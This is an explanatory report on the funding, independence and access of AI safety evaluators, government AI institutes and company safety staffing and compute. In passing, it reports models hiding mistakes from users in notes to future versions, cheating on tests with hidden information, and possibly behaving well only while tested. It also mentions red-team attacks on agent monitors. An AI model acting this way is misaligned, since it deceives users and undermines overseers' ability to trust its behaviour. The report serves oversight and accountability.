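Most independent organisations are nonprofits. They have no degree courses to teach, and a director can hire a programmer without asking a philosophy faculty.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is one of the best-known independent research organisations. It began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. It studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its donors include several foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute and people at the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office.

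METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the frontier ones. AI companies do give it large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using their models, and so cover part of its research costs.

More money hasn't solved its shortage of people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

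The table compares five independent organisations.

| Organisation | Purpose | Legal form | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Control, and the study of models that only pretend to be aligned | Nonprofit | $36 million grant in November 2025; over $70 million more recommended in 2026, for two years |
| METR | Measuring what agents can do and whether developers can contain them | Nonprofit | About $71 million raised in six months; more than 30 staff |
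| Apollo Research | Detecting and preventing scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend | Public benefit corporation | Six people assigned to OpenAI alone |
| FAR.AI | Technical research, including on robustness and deception, and events for researchers | Nonprofit | Over $30 million committed in 2025; 15 researchers, with plans for more than 30 |
| MIRI | Mainly campaigning for a halt to AI development | Nonprofit | Five people in its advocacy work in 2025 |

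Redwood relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, which helped it get started. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

FAR.AI spreads its funding risk more widely. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, and argues that having several funders helps the organisation stay independent and survive changes in funding. One of the five, the AI Safety Fund, has support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, so FAR.AI has looser rules about company money than METR.

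According to *About Apollo*, Apollo Research is now a public benefit corporation, which is a business with a stated public purpose. It offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents as they write code. Sales could make Apollo less dependent on donors, but it would then have customers to please, possibly including AI companies, which use such agents heavily.

MIRI has the least to fear from the companies, because its campaigning doesn't require access to anyone's unreleased models.

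### From Timaeus to Resolution

The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, which began in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Timaeus, the small group that Manifund's regrantors first funded, merged into it. Coefficient granted Resolution $160 million, slightly more than it had given to all technical safety research in 2025. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

Resolution will get $108 million of the $160 million as a base. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. It plans to pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff. It will also buy tokens and chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but has ruled out large training runs.

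Much of the work will be what Resolution calls semi-automated alignment theory, in which researchers use AI models to help develop mathematical arguments about how to make AI safe. Resolution argues that the best models can now make real progress on theory. It also thinks theoretical work offers more ways to check a result than experiments aimed at raising a score on some measure.

Resolution says it is working outside the AI companies because they are developing superintelligence very fast, with more resources and quicker feedback than anyone else, while rigorous alignment research has been moving "at academic speed or in small nonprofits". It wants to copy the companies' way of working, with a large group of researchers in close contact and plenty of compute, but only for safety research.

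This is a good argument for a bigger and faster organisation, but not clearly for an independent one, since a frontier company could hire the same people and give them more compute. The best reason for independence is probably that a company could also move those people to other work when a product launch was late. Resolution's researchers don't face that risk, and theorists lose less than evaluators do by working without access to a company's unreleased models.

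Resolution depends on Coefficient, its only funder for now. Few others could replace it, since Resolution's base grant alone is far larger than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole main round in 2026. If Coefficient lost confidence in Resolution's approach, Resolution might have to lay off many of the people it is now hiring. The conditional money adds to this risk because it rewards Resolution for growing quickly.

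Resolution's leaders also know who will decide on the next grant, and may avoid results or public positions that could put it at risk. Part of the base grant is for Resolution to give to other researchers, who will then depend on Coefficient indirectly.

Resolution plans to raise money from several sources once it can show success. This is sensible, but it means the organisation will be least independent in its first years, when it chooses its staff and research programme.

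### Why evaluators want to work inside companies

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that a model that can deceive people and recognise a test could behave well during the evaluation and differently afterwards. Evaluators would then need to see more than the model's answers.

Some problems first appear during training. OpenAI has reported that during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide mistakes from users. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could easily miss this.

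METR has done some work inside companies. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR and Redwood researchers also examined OpenAI's records of the July 2026 Hugging Face hack.

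Those visits were short and had a narrow purpose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic was committing to this at once. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same.

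### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see | What it can publish |
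|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, saved copies from partway through training, training data, monitoring records | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Saved copies of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records, all from that run | Findings, after redactions |
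| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests, past results | A report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can fix problems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

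Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from them for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and may remove confidential material from their reports, including evidence for their conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to do either simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under. Apollo can also describe how any redactions affect its conclusions.

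The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from any employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can find the gap in the records, it can report the gap. If the agreement doesn't cover the records for that week, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

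A rule like this stops evaluators from publishing office rumours as fact. It also makes it very hard for employees, who often know where the problems are, to raise concerns discreetly.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail the terms of its six weeks of access to OpenAI, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and workspace, but pays Transluce nothing. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report publicly which requests OpenAI turned down.

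The biggest restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. A company's newest models are usually internal at first, so the public could learn least about the most important ones. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

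Goodfire's work with OpenAI may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a poor example of outside scrutiny because it is closer to technical help than to inspection. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

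Critics say the agreements fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's Slack, its internal messaging system. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

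Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors can investigate and has set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms support the objection. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

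Mowshowitz makes a more important criticism, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Amodei had listed this check first among the evaluators' duties. The closest to such a check is a second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, which would look at how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It says assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement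 with four firms*.

Some caution about security is reasonable, because a small nonprofit that holds a frontier company's secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Even so, OpenAI hasn't yet done what Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The agreements may meet the looser White House commitment, and they give outsiders a view of OpenAI's training that they didn't have before. The lack of standards is a weak excuse for falling short of Altman's promise, because Anthropic had no standards either and went considerably further a month earlier.

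### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic announced in October that six METR researchers would work in its offices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a report by TechCrunch, says the researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

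| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert control |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including supporting evidence |
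| Comment on redactions | METR can describe them and say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. This makes METR's position much stronger than Apollo's, especially if METR finds that Anthropic has broken one of its own rules.

However, METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic has created three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. So when Anthropic cites an outside review, it matters which evaluator did it.

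### Can an evaluator be independent if it needs the company?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave.

Gyges also points to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR may find that standard hard to meet because few people have the skills it needs, and many of them have worked at the same companies.

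Money is a smaller problem for METR because it refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. It still receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, has invested in Anthropic. But Tallinn is only one of METR's many donors, and METR could lose any one of them more easily than Redwood could lose Coefficient.

The need for permission is harder to avoid, and it has already affected what METR publishes. Early in 2026, METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Customers or legislators might want such comparisons, and few people outside METR were in a position to make them. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer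 standards for what companies disclose.

According to one reader of the report, a footnote says that companies could leave the process at any time without the public knowing. If so, a company with something to hide could have withdrawn, and readers would have learned only about the companies that stayed.

An evaluator that depends on a company for access can still produce useful findings. METR reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by using hidden information, and OpenAI continued to work with METR. A company that cut off an evaluator after a critical report would also attract a lot of attention, at least if their arrangement was public. Dependence on access is more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask and how hard they contest redactions.

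Publishing the terms helps readers allow for this. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. AVERI, which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such labels would make it harder for a company to present a six-week review of selected tests as a full audit.

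While access is voluntary, an independent evaluator has no right to keep it. Anthropic and OpenAI can end it or decline to renew it, and METR, Apollo and Transluce have to write their reports knowing that.

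## What do government institutes do for safety research?

Government institutes test AI models, do their own research, fund research by others and advise ministers. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, but it has no legal power to make a company hand one over. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American companies to withhold new models from the institute. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has had legal powers over companies since August 2026.

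### What the British institute does

The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it answers to a minister. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, leaving bias and free speech to others. Alignment remained part of its work, and five months later it launched a fund for alignment research.

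DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. McAleese's 2025 headcount gave it 50. Recent growth may explain some of the difference, and some of the technical staff may build software rather than do research, but the gap is another sign that his total was too low.

Much of the institute's work is testing models before release to find out what they could help an attacker do and whether their safeguards hold. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it built for running tests. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

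Some of the institute's research is about how to test models. In July 2026 it warned that tests run on small compute budgets can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a model that fails to break into a computer system on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If that is right, a state-funded institute will have an advantage over small nonprofit evaluators, which will find it harder to pay for the most useful tests.

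The institute's advice can reach the prime minister quickly. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham repeated this warning to a committee of MPs the next day and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

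This was a big change for Burnham. AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* The letter wasn't the only cause, because a cyberattack, apparently with help from AI, had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. But few outside research groups could have got their views to the prime minister that week.

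### Can it make companies share their models?

No. The institute gets its access through voluntary agreements with the main developers, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that.

In September 2026 Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. But according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute acknowledged that month that no organisation outside the United States, itself included, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when the model was released.

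According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the interruption lasted 17 days. By 12 October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models, after talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models but wouldn't promise more than that. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

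Parliament could require companies to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain. This would strengthen the institute's position, but the American government might tell a company not to share a model that Britain requires it to submit. Ministers have announced a narrower plan to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. That would help officials learn from incidents, but it wouldn't guarantee them early access to models.

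### How other countries' institutes compare

The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also tests models under voluntary agreements. In June 2025 the department dropped "safety" from CAISI's name and gave the centre a mission closer to the interests of American industry. CAISI was to be companies' main government contact for testing and to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was also to assess foreign rivals' models and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

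That September CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be correct, but CAISI's mission gives it a reason to welcome such results.

CAISI has much less money than its British counterpart. Mint's *AI oversight* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year and the British institute's at about £66 million (roughly $88 million), and calls the British institute the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge AI. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* promised the British institute another £120 million. Spread over four years, that would raise its annual budget by nearly half. However, the September dispute showed that a bigger budget doesn't ensure that an institute can test models first. The leading developers are mostly American, and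 the American government can ask them to give its own agencies priority.

The EU's AI Office is a regulator as well as a centre of expertise. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from companies and evaluate their general-purpose models. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company may tell a research institute things that it would hide from an office that can fine it. The British institute's lack of such powers is probably one reason companies have been willing to work with it.

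Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Singapore's is at a university. The network that links these institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Canada and Australia have kept "safety" in their own institutes' names, and both help fund Britain's alignment fund.

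### State money for outside researchers

Governments also pay for safety research at universities and nonprofits. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk science. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) does the same for the American military, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major funder of American university research.

| Programme | Money | Who chooses the projects |
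|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, Britain | Over £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists | A selection board, after review by an expert panel |
| Safeguarded AI, Britain | £59 million from ARIA | A programme director |
| AI Forge, United States | About $750,000 to $3 million an award | A forum that DARPA, NSF and CAISI govern jointly |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, Britain | £100 million from the government, plus up to £200 million in company contributions | Not yet announced |

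The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and the project funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. The project was nearly as selective as the grantmaking.ai round, and its grants were about 20 times as large.

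Each shortlisted applicant worked with a "research sponsor" from the AI Security Institute, typically for three weeks, to improve the proposal. Sponsors also reviewed the first-stage applications, but *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) bars them from the final panel because they might favour proposals they had helped to write. The rule is sensible and stricter than Coefficient Giving's practice.

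The project attracted people from well outside the usual AI safety organisations. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives to study how to control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

Another grant went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit. Bengio is on the project's expert advisory board, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). The rules give the final decision to the selection board and require conflict-of-interest checks. There is no sign that Bengio influenced the award, but the institute presented LawZero as the first of its three example projects without mentioning his advisory role or explaining how it had dealt with the conflict.

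The project normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on their progress, so a small nonprofit without savings could struggle to pay its staff in the meantime. A philanthropist, by contrast, can send the whole grant at the start.

The fund is also modest. Its total of about $36 million is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research in 2025. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, questions whether safety investment on this scale can keep pace with the industry's growth.

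The programme may also be a one-off. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said applications for a second round would open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer the institute not to become a research funder, because they don't want to overstretch its technical staff. Helping 101 applicants rewrite their proposals must have taken a lot of time that those staff could have spent testing models.

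ARIA relies much more on individual judgement. It appoints a programme director, who designs a programme around an ambitious idea and chooses the teams to carry it out. David Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI to develop systems with mathematical evidence that they will stay within specified limits. This model is like regranting with a far larger budget. It lets ARIA back an idea that a committee might find too strange, but a mistake by the director could waste tens of millions of pounds.

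AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF announced in June 2026, has a more practical aim: DARPA expects its research to help companies and federal agencies adopt AI faster. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists the subjects as interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Control is a good choice because so few conference papers cover it that a few awards of this size could make a noticeable difference.

A nonprofit will run AI Forge's forum, according to Granted AI (2026). EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* reports that the two agencies asked only American universities to describe what they could offer, and that projects will last up to a year. A year is too short for a doctorate, and a professor who has to hire someone first could lose months of that time. Participants will have to share their results with each other, preferably as open-source software, so the research should be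 useful beyond the military.

In October 2026, the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Only some of this is safety research in the sense of preventing harm from AI. The lab will work on both natural pathogens and those people create with a chatbot's help, and vaccines are useful against either.

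### Do company contributions compromise the research?

OpenAI has given the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its total funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it, but Manifund notes that the project hasn't published how much each funder gave.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only lets the project fund more of the proposals that experts have already vetted. The timing supports this, since applications closed in September 2025 and the British government announced OpenAI's contribution the following February.

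Anthropic and Amazon joined the AI Security Institute's funding programme at the start. The institute's *How to apply* lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favour research that suits its business. The institute also told applicants that any limits on publishing their results would depend partly on who funded them. It could settle both worries by publishing how much each company gave, which projects the money funded and what restrictions came with it.

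The institute's own testing depends very little on OpenAI's money. The £5.6 million was a single grant for outside researchers, and the institute's annual budget is more than ten times as large.

The companies matter much more to the biosecurity lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million in compute and model credits from OpenAI, and up to £100 million from Anthropic in credits, model access and technical support. Together, these contributions could make up two-thirds of the lab's initial backing. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they encourage British scientists to build their work around the companies' products.

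The government responds that the lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, which should make it harder for the companies to steer the research. This structure does less about a second conflict of interest. The British government is accepting large gifts from two companies whose models its own institute tests, so ministers now have another reason to avoid offending them.

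Even without the gifts, the institute would need the companies' goodwill, as METR and Apollo do.

### Keeping staff and political support

A government institute can draw on expertise that nonprofits rarely have. Adam Beaumont, who was running the British institute at the end of 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the wiki entry *AI Security Institute*. Officials with access to secret intelligence can judge whether a model's answers would help a real attacker, without having to publish the dangerous details.

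The institute pays its technical staff more than ordinary civil service scales allow, but less than AI companies do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has recruited well despite this. Keeping people is harder now that philanthropists can also outbid the government. Geoffrey Irving left the institute to lead Resolution, whose $160 million grant is nearly twice the institute's annual budget. He is still working on alignment, but the government has lost someone who could tell ministers whether a company's safety claims were sound.

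Political support has been steadier in Britain than in the United States. Three British prime ministers from two parties have kept the institute, and its budget has grown. The US government rewrote CAISI's mission less than five months after a new president took office. Neither country legally requires companies to show the institute their models before release, so a future government could weaken either institute by no longer asking companies to cooperate.

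## How much of an AI company's people and computing power goes to safety?

Frontier AI companies publish very little about how they divide their staff and compute, so outsiders can't say exactly how much goes to safety. The best outside estimate is that about 3% of employees at four of them had safety jobs in early 2026. Anthropic has said that 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. Both figures depend heavily on what counts as safety work and what total it is compared with. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for safety, but the team it set up for the work never got close to that amount.

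### How many employees work on safety?

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, had identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so safety staff made up at most 3.4%. Olson had asked Glass.ai for the count because the companies declined to say how many safety staff they had.

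Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. According to the column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm defined safety work broadly, including keeping AI systems secure and preventing harm to users' mental health as well as alignment. It also looked for safety staff among fellows on temporary contracts, participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". Some of these people probably didn't work on safety full-time. But a search like this misses employees who say little about their jobs online, and Olson accepts that it probably left some out.

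OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none of them offered another number. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work, and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people have the job of reducing risks from advanced AI. This may well be true, since an engineer who spends half the week on a model's safeguards is hard to spot on LinkedIn, but Anthropic could have counted these people far more easily than Glass.ai could.

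McAleese's estimate for a slightly different set of four companies was much lower, at 90 full-time equivalents, probably mostly because he defined safety work more narrowly.

Safety staff also appear to make up a larger share of Anthropic's workforce than of the other three companies' combined, which the four-company average doesn't show. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, gave the company's total headcount a month before the Glass.ai estimate. On that figure, Anthropic's 119 safety staff would be about 6% of its workforce. The other three companies would have 254 safety staff among roughly 9,000 employees, or a little under 3%.

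### What if only researchers count?

A company's total staff includes salespeople, lawyers and accountants, who do neither safety nor capability research. Safety researchers as a share of all researchers, rather than of all staff, would show more about a company's research priorities, but nobody has published that figure.

Safety's share of research staff is almost certainly higher than its 3.4% share of all employees. If a third of the 11,000 employees were researchers, the 373 safety staff would equal about 10% of the research workforce. If only a fifth were, the figure would be 17%. However, some of the 373 work on security or product safeguards and wouldn't count as researchers. If only half of the 373 counted, the figures would fall to about 5% and 8%.

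The difference between the two ways of counting is likely to grow, because the companies are hiring many people to sell their products. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's vacancies in March 2026, up from 17% a year earlier, while research made up 12%. At OpenAI, sales and related roles made up 28% and research 7%. Vacancies don't show how many people already work in each area, and one advert can lead to several hires or none.

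By November, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees. It would have needed about 315 safety staff to keep the share that Glass.ai's figures imply for early 2026. If it had fewer, safety's share of the company fell, but hiring salespeople could entirely explain the drop. The share of all employees is therefore a poor measure of whether safety research is keeping up with capability research, and it gets less reliable as the companies grow.

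### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, who had worked on learning from human feedback at DeepMind. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined it.

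In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI also promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on aligning superintelligent systems, spread over four years. OpenAI described the new team as its main bet, but expected many other teams to contribute. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount".

In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team, which was less than a year old, and moving them to other jobs in the company.

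In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received the promised compute. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and was never anywhere near 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra chips between the quarterly reviews. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 that used a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

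Five of the sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, and without him the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had been there from the beginning. If so, the promise was already in trouble while Sutskever, one of the company's founders, was leading the team.

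The account Kahn's sources gave is credible. They agreed on the main point, and Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". But all the sources were anonymous, because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and those who had worked closely with the team may have taken its side. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did reply to Leike, thanking him and saying OpenAI would concentrate more on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about how to make future ones safe.

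### What could the 20% have meant?

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The phrase "to date" was a bigger ambiguity for outsiders. It limits the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but the South China Morning Post left it out when reporting the announcement. The newspaper's readers could easily have thought that safety would get a fifth of everything OpenAI acquired over the next four years.

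The table shows how much this matters, assuming that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year and that the company's total compute then tripled every year. That rate is realistic, because OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

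| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including new chips | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Most of the 2023 commitment in year 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 0.5% |
| OpenAI's total compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 100% |

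The most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge gives safety research 40 times as much compute as the least generous readings. OpenAI could have kept the pledge by setting aside 20 units of compute every year, while safety's share fell from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth.

The wording also makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise. If the company had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it could have given the team 1% in the first year and still been on schedule. It could also have counted compute used by other teams. But OpenAI didn't give Kahn either explanation, and neither fits well with the fact that it disbanded its main team for this work after ten months. The company clearly failed to do what most people thought it had promised.

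A better promise would have specified how much compute the company would provide each year and who would receive it. The team could then have cited that amount when the company turned down its requests.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

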